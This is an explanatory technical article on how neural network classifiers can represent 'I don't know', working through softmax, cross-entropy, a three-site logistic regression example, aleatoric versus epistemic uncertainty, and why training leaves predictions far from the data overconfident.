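# How a neural network classifier can represent "I don't know"

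## What a classifier trained by backpropagation outputs

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sensor readings, into a fixed list of classes. For each input it returns one number per class. The numbers are positive and sum to one, so users read them as probabilities. For example, a classifier with three classes might return 0.97 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "fox". It returns three such numbers for any image of the right size, including a picture of a teapot. Its list has no entry for "none of these" or "too few examples to tell".

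Researchers have proposed several ways for a classifier trained by backpropagation to represent "I don't know." It can withhold its answer when its largest probability is low, or it can have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, compare several models that fit the data equally well, or train the network to output an amount of evidence along with its answer.

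### From scores to probabilities

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, each hidden unit outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features. The final layer uses these features to compute one unbounded score, called a logit, for each class.

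Logits can be negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

probability of class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities. Bridle named the function in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper for the 1989 NIPS conference, and described it as a smooth version of picking the maximum. It keeps the classes in the same order as their logits, but small changes in the logits make small changes in the output, which training requires.

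### How training sets the weights

A network is trained on inputs whose classes are known, using a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit those classes. Classifiers generally use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training data. For a single input, a probability of 0.98 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.02, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

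Early neural networks used squared error as their loss. Baum and Wilczek, in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and maximizing the log likelihood, and Bridle explained simply why the logarithm is the natural score. Suppose the classifier picks each example's class at random, using its own output probabilities. The chance that it labels the whole training set correctly is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct classes. Maximizing that product is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, which is the sum of the losses on the individual examples.

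Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently in a network with hidden layers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes the state of every unit from the input upwards. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, until it has a derivative for every weight. The paper uses squared error, but the same two passes also work for cross-entropy.

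Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU unit and no biases, the input is 4, and the correct class is class 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit outputs max(0, 0.5 × 4) = 2. The second weight is 1, so the logit of class 1 is 2. The other class's logit is fixed at zero, so softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.881.

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. Bridle showed that with softmax and cross-entropy, this derivative is the output minus the target, here 0.881 − 1 = −0.119. For the second weight, the derivative is this error times the hidden unit's output, −0.119 × 2 = −0.238. For the first weight, it is the error times the second weight times the input, −0.119 × 1 × 4 = −0.477. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.548 and 1.024, and the probability of class 1 at this input rises from 0.881 to 0.904. In practice, training repeats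 this over many examples and with far more weights.

### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

A classifier's confidence on an input is the largest class probability in its output. A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Checking calibration requires a set of labelled cases, because a single answer can only be right or wrong.

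An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, like the teapot above. To test whether a score can detect such inputs, researchers mix familiar and OOD inputs and often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

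### The three-site example

Suppose we want to classify cases as class 1 or class 0 from a single measured quantity x. We have 300 labelled observations, 100 at each of three values of x. Class 1 contains 2 of the 100 observations at x = −4, 50 at x = 0 and 98 at x = 4. The task is to predict the class at x = 0, x = 2 and x = 40.

The simplest two-class classifier has no hidden units. The logit of class 0 is fixed at zero and the logit of class 1 is wx + b, where x is the input, w is a weight and b is a bias. Softmax then reduces to the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b))), which gives the probability of class 1. Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

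Gradient descent can start with w and b both at zero, so that every prediction is 0.5. Each observation then contributes (output − target) × x to the gradient for w. At x = 4 the outputs sum to 50, but 98 observations belong to class 1, so the site contributes 4 × (50 − 98) = −192. The site at x = −4 contributes the same amount, −4 × (50 − 2) = −192. The middle site contributes nothing because x is zero there. Averaged over the 300 observations, the gradient is −1.28, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.128. The next step moves it to about 0.223. The bias stays at zero because the outputs at x = 4 fall short of the class 1 count by as much as the outputs at x = −4 exceed it.

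The steps shrink as the predictions approach the data, and they stop when the output at x = 4 is 0.98. That requires 4w = ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 = 3.89, so w = 0.973. The loss for this model has only one minimum, so any other starting point leads to the same curve. A ReLU network with two hidden units that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and final weights of 0.973 and −0.973, also gives exactly the logit 0.973x.

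| x | Observations | Observed share of class 1 | Logit of class 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100 | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 1.95 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0 | – | 38.9 | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At the three sites, the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies. The probabilities in the other two rows, where there are no observations, come from the same straight line. The logit at x = 2 is half of ln 49, which is ln 7, and odds of 7 to 1 give a probability of 0.875. The logit at x = 40 is ten times the logit at x = 4, so the odds are 49 to the tenth power, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ to 1. Double-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1. Yet the most lopsided site in the data has odds of only 49 to 1, and the nearest observation to x = 40 is 36 units away, more than four times the width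 of the whole data set.

The classifier outputs only the last column, and no value in it means "no observations here". A user who sees 0.875 at x = 2 cannot tell from that number that there are no observations there, and the near-certainty at x = 40 looks as if it came from overwhelming evidence. At x = 0, the model outputs 0.5 before training, when w is zero, and still outputs 0.5 after 100 observations at that point, so the output doesn't distinguish a starting value from an observed even split.

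### Where the question comes from

Researchers recognised this gap soon after backpropagation came into wide use. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, a paper for the 1990 NIPS conference, wanted a network that read handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories to produce an "error bar" as well as a best guess. They argued that a training set never contains enough information to fix the weights exactly, so a definite input still has a range of possible outputs. This may be because the data is noisy or because there is too little of it, and having too little data is a problem even when every label is perfect.

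The method computes error bars for the network's outputs in two steps. First, it approximates the range of weights that fit the training data, using the curvature of the loss around its minimum. Where the loss is flat in some direction, the weights can move a long way in that direction without making the fit much worse. Second, it computes how sensitive each output is to such movements. An output gets a wide error bar if it is sensitive to weights that the data constrain only loosely.

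Denker and LeCun were also wary of building softmax into the network. They had "numerous difficulties" training with it, and they preferred to train without the constraint and convert the outputs afterwards. To do this, they collected the outputs for a separate set of labelled digits and looked at where each class fell. Zeros and ones formed two clear clusters with a small region between them where the system could reject the input, while threes and fives were much harder to separate. After some approximations that they called "ruthless", their conversion formula became a generalised softmax. This simplified formula is practical in the way softmax is, but it no longer includes the width of the error bar for the individual input.

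MacKay expressed the same concern in Bayesian terms in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992). He argued that a classifier should average its outputs over all plausible parameter settings, weighting each by its probability given the data, instead of using only the single best setting. This averaging "moderates" the outputs, or makes them less extreme, and MacKay found that it improved performance.

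Engineers who wanted to use networks in industry approached the problem by measuring how much an input differs from the training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error, one that made it hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use. He proposed a way to measure an input's novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994), in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, wrote that a system for helping nuclear plant operators diagnose disturbances should classify a disturbance outside its accumulated knowledge as "don't know". They pointed out that standard multilayer networks contain no measure of how close a new case is to the training set. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) does have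 one, because it classifies a case by its distance to stored reference points.

AI safety researchers took up the question for a different reason. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight problems. The task is to train systems that detect when the training data leave the classification of a new case highly underdetermined, and that then ask a person. Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems that learn human preferences from examples, which would need to recognise when those examples are too limited a basis for a critical decision. Soares and Fallenstein had coined the name in 2014, and Amodei and colleagues discussed a very similar problem in 2016 as robustness to distributional change.

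Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with an old parable about an army network trained to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A Soviet tank on a cloudy day fits one class by its shape and the other by its lighting, and the training photographs don't show which of the two matters. A better classifier would detect that this combination was missing from its training data and ask about it. Taylor and colleagues also set a stricter standard than the earlier engineering work. They wanted a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after some initial period, a standard that 95% accuracy does not meet.

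People disagree about how far this problem has been solved. In one exchange on an AI safety forum, a participant guessed that existing networks could already reach 99.9999% or 99.99999% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, if they could answer "I don't know" on the most confusing 0.2% of the images. Another replied that he had seen no method for doing this and that a meaningful "I don't know" was still cutting-edge research. The first participant suggested calibrating the network's probabilities and then declining to answer whenever none of them reached 90%. The second agreed that this might work for MNIST but doubted that it would work on more complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. He also wondered whether anyone had tried training networks on random noise and abstract shapes, all labelled "garbage".

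## Ambiguous, under-sampled and unfamiliar inputs

A handwritten character can be hard for a digit classifier to label for different reasons. It may look halfway between a 4 and a 9, a shape people produce when writing either digit. It may be a clear 7 in a style that is rare in the training set. Or it may be a letter, so none of the ten possible answers is right. "I don't know" would be a sensible response to each, but it would mean something different in each case.

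### Three meanings of "I don't know"

Classes overlap when inputs that look the same belong to different classes. Even someone who knew the exact class probabilities for such an input couldn't reliably name its class. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. The usual example is flipping a fair coin, where even the best model gives heads a probability of 0.5.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the class probabilities are. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't speak Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of the result of a coin flip, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

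An input is novel if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. If we show a photograph of an airplane to a classifier that sorts cats from dogs, neither answer is right, and training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not change that. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this "ontological" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate.

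In the three-site example, the uncertainty at x = 0 is almost entirely aleatoric, because the 100 observations there split evenly between the classes. The uncertainty at x = 2 is epistemic, because there are no observations there. The sites on either side constrain the class probability at x = 2 only if we assume that this probability changes smoothly with x.

There are no observations at x = 40 either, so the uncertainty there is epistemic too, but this input may also be novel. Suppose x is a blood measurement and no patient in the data had a value above 4. A reading of 40 might come from a very ill patient, who belongs to one of the two classes, or from a broken instrument, in which case neither class applies. The airplane is a clearer case of novelty because we know the right answer is missing from the list of classes.

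### Why one probability vector is not enough

Suppose that before seeing any data, we treat every value between 0 and 1 as an equally plausible probability of class 1 at x = 0. The average of these values is 0.5, so we predict 0.5. We then observe 100 cases, 50 of them in class 1. The plausible values now lie mostly between 0.40 and 0.60, but their average is still 0.5, so our prediction doesn't change.

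The two cases differ in how much one more observation changes the prediction. An observation from class 1 moves it from 0.5 to 0.667 if we had no data, but only from 0.5 to 0.505 if we had 100 observations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace this distinction to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who remarked that not knowing the chances of two events is quite different from knowing that the chances are equal.

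With two classes, a probability vector contains only one free number, because its entries sum to one. That number gives the chance of class 1, so the vector can't also show how well the data support that estimate. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over possible class-probability vectors, and its spread shows how loosely the data constrain them. Ensembles (sets of separately trained networks) and Bayesian neural networks (which keep a distribution over their weights) approximate this second-order distribution.

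A single vector is equivalent to a second-order distribution with all its weight on one point. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to any predictor that outputs one vector, no matter how little data it had.

Some Bayesians argue that the distinction is unnecessary because, when someone has to choose a class immediately, only the average probability affects which choice is best. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices, but point out that people can often refuse to decide, wait, or collect more information. Ten new observations at x = 0 would help someone who had none much more than someone who already had 100.

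### Splitting entropy into two parts

The most common way to put numbers on this distinction uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits.

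Given a second-order distribution, or a few models that stand in for one, we can calculate entropy in two ways. We can average the class probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which gives the total uncertainty. We can also take the entropy of each model's output and average those, which gives the expected entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the true class probabilities:

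total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

Researchers usually interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the average unpredictability that would remain if we knew which class probabilities were correct. They interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models both output 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each output also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one model instead outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and total entropy stay the same, but each output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

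| What we know about the probability of class 1 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both output 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two models, 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No observations, all values equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same, after 100 evenly split observations | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The last two rows describe two situations that both lead to a prediction of 0.5. The mutual information distinguishes them, but only if there is more than one model. The single fitted curve from the three-site example outputs 0.875 at x = 2, which has an entropy of 0.54 bits. With only one model, the mutual information is always zero, so the formula counts all 0.54 bits as aleatoric even though there is no data at x = 2. At x = 40, where the curve gives class 1 a probability of almost 1, both the aleatoric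 and epistemic parts are practically zero.

### Hard cases

A blurred digit could be a 4 or a 9. The two classes overlap if the classifier receives only the blurred image, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. More blurred training images would not remove it, but a sharper camera would. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which a second measurement separates two overlapping classes, and conclude that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, including which features the classifier receives. Adding features tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only in a model that ignores the die's exact motion, but adds that some randomness in fundamental physics may be part of the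 theory itself.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) call this removable part "specification uncertainty". It is how much a clearer input would be expected to reduce the best possible predictor's uncertainty. Suppose the blurred image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and a sharp image would reduce the chance of error to 10%. The uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the specification uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Only the remaining 0.47 bits are aleatoric in the stricter sense.

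Vashurin and colleagues tested this on language models with 1,000 questions, each in a complete and a damaged version. With one of the Gemma models, specification uncertainty detected the damaged questions with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for total uncertainty and 0.52, barely above chance, for the epistemic part. Specification uncertainty was only slightly better than the total at detection, but a high value also indicates that rewording the question would help.

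A classifier can also be uncertain because it has seen few examples of a class. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes has 1,000 training photographs, of which three show foxes. That is enough data for a fair estimate of how often foxes turn up, but too few fox photographs to show much of the variety in how foxes look. The uncertainty about a new fox photograph is therefore largely epistemic, and more fox photographs would reduce it. The usual measures can miss this uncertainty when the average predicted probability of "fox" is low. If several models give "fox" an average probability of 0.01, the variance across the models can't exceed 0.0099, however strongly they disagree.

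In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) show that a class's exact share of the mutual information also shrinks towards zero as its average probability does. They propose dividing each class's variance by twice its average probability. For the same variance, a class with an average of 0.01 then scores 50 times as high as a class with an average of 0.5. They tested this on photographs of the retina, where a classifier must not miss the severe grades of diabetic eye disease. Using the scores of the severe grades instead of mutual information to decide which photographs to refer lowered their measure of missed severe cases by 34.7%.

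The last hard case is a family of models that can't represent the true probabilities. Suppose the three sites had different data, with class 1 containing 98 of the 100 observations at x = −4, 2 at x = 0 and 98 at x = 4. A logit of the form wx + b can't go down and then up, so the best fit is a flat line at the overall share of class 1, a probability of 0.66. With more data, all the plausible models in this family converge on 0.66, and the mutual information goes to zero. The formula then gives 0.92 bits of aleatoric uncertainty at each site, when the true figure is 0.14.

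Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this "model uncertainty" and count it as epistemic, because a better choice of model would remove it. They say it is very hard to quantify, and that most methods assume the model family is adequate. Large neural networks come much closer to meeting that assumption, because they can represent almost any pattern. But this flexibility also means that many different networks fit sparse data equally well, which makes it less certain which of them is right.

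### Disputes about the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but reject the usual interpretation. In their main example, shown in the table above, epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum when all probabilities are equally plausible, because we then know as little as possible. Yet the mutual information in that case is only 0.28 bits. It reaches 1 bit when we know that the probability is either 0 or 1, which is a good deal of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

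The mutual information of 0.28 measures how much more predictable the next label would become if we learned the true class probability. Learning that the probability is 0.6 would hardly help us predict the label, while learning that it is 0 or 1 would make the label certain. Mutual information is useful, but it doesn't measure how much evidence we have.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If those maximums are the same, aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero, even if the labels are noisy. They also trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the data stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew.

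In another test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Both the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates rose with an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate rose with a Laplace approximation, which samples plausible weights around a single trained network.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities, such as noise in the data, error on a test set and the amount by which a model's uncertainty would fall with more data. The paper treats mutual information as an estimate of that last quantity, which can be very inaccurate. It suggests starting from the decision to be made and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available choice, given current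 beliefs, and its reducible part is how much that loss would fall after collecting particular data. If the decision is simply to guess the class at x = 2, where the fitted curve gives 0.875, the expected error rate is 0.125. This figure relies on the curve being right. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses this gap between belief and reality by adding a term for bias, so that one measure of risk covers both uncertainty and bias.

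*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual way of measuring it. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. Suppose all the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second place, every label equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information at the second place stays at 1 bit however much training data we collect, even though a single observation there would reduce it to zero.

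The same problem arises at x = 40 if we drop the assumption that the logit is a straight line. A million more observations at x = −4, 0 and 4 would then give us no information about the logit at x = 40. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. One could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. Young replies that this already makes reducibility depend on which data one can collect, and that many systems act on the narrower definition by requesting more samples from the usual source.

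The best measure of uncertainty may depend on its purpose. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information worked best for detecting OOD inputs, while a measure based on the error rate worked best for choosing which examples to label. For deciding when to withhold an answer, the best measure was the one that matched how wrong answers were penalized.

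### A yardstick for "I don't know"

These cases suggest that a classifier that adequately represents "I don't know" should distinguish the inputs below and still give an answer where the data support one.

| Input | Evidence | Adequate response |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 100 observations, 98 in class 1 | Answer class 1, with a probability near 0.98 |
| x = 0 | 100 observations, evenly split | Give a probability near 0.5 and show that it is well supported |
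| x = 2 | None here, but sites on both sides | Show that a wide range of probabilities is plausible |
| x = 40 | None within 36 units | Show that almost any probability is plausible, and flag the input as unfamiliar |
| Airplane | No such class | Indicate that none of the classes may apply |

The response to an input should also change only with evidence relevant to that input. Labelling 100 cases at x = 2 should narrow the range there, but labelling more cases at x = 0 should not make the classifier confident at x = 40. Ideally, the response would also show the user whether to get a better image (for a blurred digit), collect more labels (at x = 2), or add a new class or ask a person to judge (for an airplane).

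A method can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at choosing which answers to withhold, but several methods, including ensembles, were clearly better at detecting images from outside the collection.

Good calibration is not enough either. In Young's example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 at the second place is perfectly calibrated when we average over the possible values of the hidden bit, even though one observation there would make the answer certain. In the three-site example, the fitted curve matches the observed frequencies exactly at all three sites. A calibration check on new cases from those sites would show no problem, because it would include no cases from x = 2 or x = 40.

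## Why the training loss leaves unsampled regions open

In the three-site example, the fitted curve gives class 1 a probability of 0.875 at x = 2 and almost exactly 1 at x = 40. More training wouldn't make either prediction less confident, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs at those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

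### The argument step by step

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the observations. In the three-site example, the only outputs it contains are the probabilities of class 1 at the three sites, p(−4), p(0) and p(4):

loss = −(1/3) × [0.02 ln p(−4) + 0.98 ln(1 − p(−4)) + 0.5 ln p(0) + 0.5 ln(1 − p(0)) + 0.98 ln p(4) + 0.02 ln(1 − p(4))]

The lowest possible loss is 0.296, and any function that outputs 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 at the three sites reaches it. The formula doesn't contain p(2) or p(40). It contains the share of observations in each class but not their number, so a million observations per site, split in the same proportions, would give the same loss and the same fitted curve.

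The training gradient is also an average over the observations, so it has no term for the error at x = 40. A training step can still change the output there, because the network uses the same weights for every input, but only as a side effect of fitting the three sites.

A flexible network can fit the three sites in many ways. For example, we can add this expression to the logit, where c is any number:

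c × [max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)]

The bracket equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 at all three sites. Setting c to −1.946 lowers the probability at x = 2 from 0.875 to 0.5, and setting it to −3.892 lowers it to 0.125, but the loss stays at 0.296. Large networks can change in many such ways. If a network has more weights than distinct training inputs, its weights can always move in some direction that leaves every training output unchanged, at least to first order.

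Something other than the loss must therefore determine the network's outputs away from the data. If the logit must be a straight line, the architecture alone determines the prediction at x = 40. In a more flexible network, the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) also affect it.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the wrong pattern helps predict the labels in the training data. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, because those marks helped it predict the labels. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that would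 also work outside the training distribution fits the data just as well, but the procedure may return a different one.

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same systems several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did about equally well on familiar data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe particular behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by counting the ways to fit the data that give different predictions on OOD inputs.

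### A hidden unit that is never active on the data

If the ReLU network from the three-site example has another hidden unit that outputs max(0, x − 10), that unit outputs zero at x = −4, 0 and 4. The gradient for its output weight is the error times the unit's output, so it is zero for every observation. The gradients for its incoming weight and bias are also zero, because a ReLU has zero slope where its input is negative. Gradient descent therefore never changes this unit's weights or bias.

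At x = 40 the unit outputs 30, so if its output weight starts at −1.946, the logit falls from 38.9 to 38.9 − 58.4 = −19.5. The probability of class 1 drops from almost 1 to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the loss doesn't change. The predicted class at x = 40 depends only on whether the starting weight was above or below −1.297.

A second inactive unit, max(0, x − 20), can make the network's prediction uncertain. With an output weight of 0.973, it adds 19.5 to the logit at x = 40, which brings the logit to zero. The probability is then exactly 0.5 at every x from 20 upwards.

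| Terms added to the logit | Loss | Probability at x = 4 | At x = 10 | At x = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.296 | 0.98 | 0.99994 | almost 1 |
| −1.946 max(0, x − 10) | 0.296 | 0.98 | 0.99994 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same, plus 0.973 max(0, x − 20) | 0.296 | 0.98 | 0.99994 | 0.5 |

The last network is still far too confident at x = 10, but moving its two bends from 10 and 20 to 4 and 8 would fix that without changing the loss. The 0.5 at x = 40 would avoid false certainty, but it wouldn't fully express "I don't know" because it would look the same as the well-supported 0.5 at x = 0.

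Large networks can therefore represent cautious functions, but the cross-entropy loss does nothing to steer training towards them.

*Open-Category Classification*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes adding a penalty to the loss based on the share of the input space that a classifier assigns to its known classes. Training would then favor a small, simple region around the training examples, and the classifier would label everything else unknown. That share is hard to measure because nobody can check every possible image. The post suggests estimating it in a compressed representation of the images, but reports no experiments. Another approach is to train on sampled outliers that represent the empty space.

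### Weight decay and the optimiser

Real training does favour some functions that fit the data over others. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty gives the inactive units a gradient, but the gradient pushes their output weights towards zero. The two units that brought the probability at x = 40 to 0.5 add to the penalty without improving the fit, so weight decay removes them and the probability returns to almost 1.

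Stronger weight decay also flattens the straight line, but the logit at x = 40 is always ten times the logit at x = 4. Weight decay strong enough to lower the probability at x = 40 to 0.6 would therefore lower the probability at x = 4 to 0.51, even though the data there support 0.98.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) describes which functions small weights favour when a network has one input and one hidden ReLU layer of unlimited width. The smallest weight norm that can produce a function f, leaving biases out of the count, is

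max(∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|)

The first term measures how much the function bends in total, and the second adds its slopes at the two far ends. For the logit in the three-site example, the minimum norm of a function that fits all three sites is 0.973, while the cautious function with bends at 10 and 20 has a norm of 2.92. Every function that reaches the minimum is straight from x = −4 to x = 4. Beyond x = 4 it may flatten, but it never turns back down, so it gives class 1 a probability of at least 0.98 at x = 40.

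Gradient descent also favours some functions over others without any explicit penalty, an effect researchers call implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues studied it for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Data are separable if a linear boundary can divide the classes without errors. The three-site data are not separable, because each site contains both classes. They become separable if we drop the middle site and suppose that all 100 observations at x = −4 belong to class 0 and all 100 at x = 4 to class 1.

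No finite weight then minimises the loss, since a larger weight always brings the outputs closer to 0 and 1. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. The direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. With a step size of 0.1, the logit at x = 4 is about 7.4 after 1,000 steps and 14.3 after a million. The logit at x = 40 is ten times as large in both cases. A single observation at each site would give the same numbers, so the extra confidence comes entirely from longer training.

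*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard mathematical bounds predict good accuracy for large-margin classifiers on new data from the training distribution. These bounds don't cover x = 40, which lies outside that distribution. The maximum-margin result also depends on the optimiser and the loss. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a widely used optimiser, reached a different solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result holds for a large family of losses but fails for those that fall off too slowly, such as in proportion to an inverse power of the logit. Whatever direction the weights take, a linear logit keeps growing with distance from the boundary, and a theorem gives a similar result for ReLU networks.

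For ReLU networks, Soudry and colleagues proved their result only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer after the set of active units has stopped changing. But they observed the same pattern when they trained a full image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues argue that this rise doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is sensible if users need only the predicted class, but the probabilities became less reliable.

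### Shared weights

The inactive unit is an extreme case. Most hidden units are active both at some training inputs and in regions without data, so fitting the data also changes the outputs in those regions. In the first training step of the three-site example, w rises from 0 to 0.128, which raises the logit by 0.26 at x = 2, 0.51 at x = 4 and 5.1 at x = 40. Shared weights let a digit classifier recognise a 7 it has never seen, but they also make it confident on inputs where nobody has checked whether that confidence is justified.

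Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, examined how reliable this sharing is. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, the same hidden units are active and the logits are linear functions of the input. Ideally, we would estimate the error in each region from the training examples inside it, but in deep networks the vast majority of test inputs fall in regions with no training examples, where a standard error bound is infinite.

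Ji and colleagues therefore also count examples from other regions, giving more weight to regions where nearly the same units are active. This gives every region a density of training examples, even if it contains none itself. With N training examples and a small probability δ that the bound fails, their bound is

error bound = weighted training error + (1 / density) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

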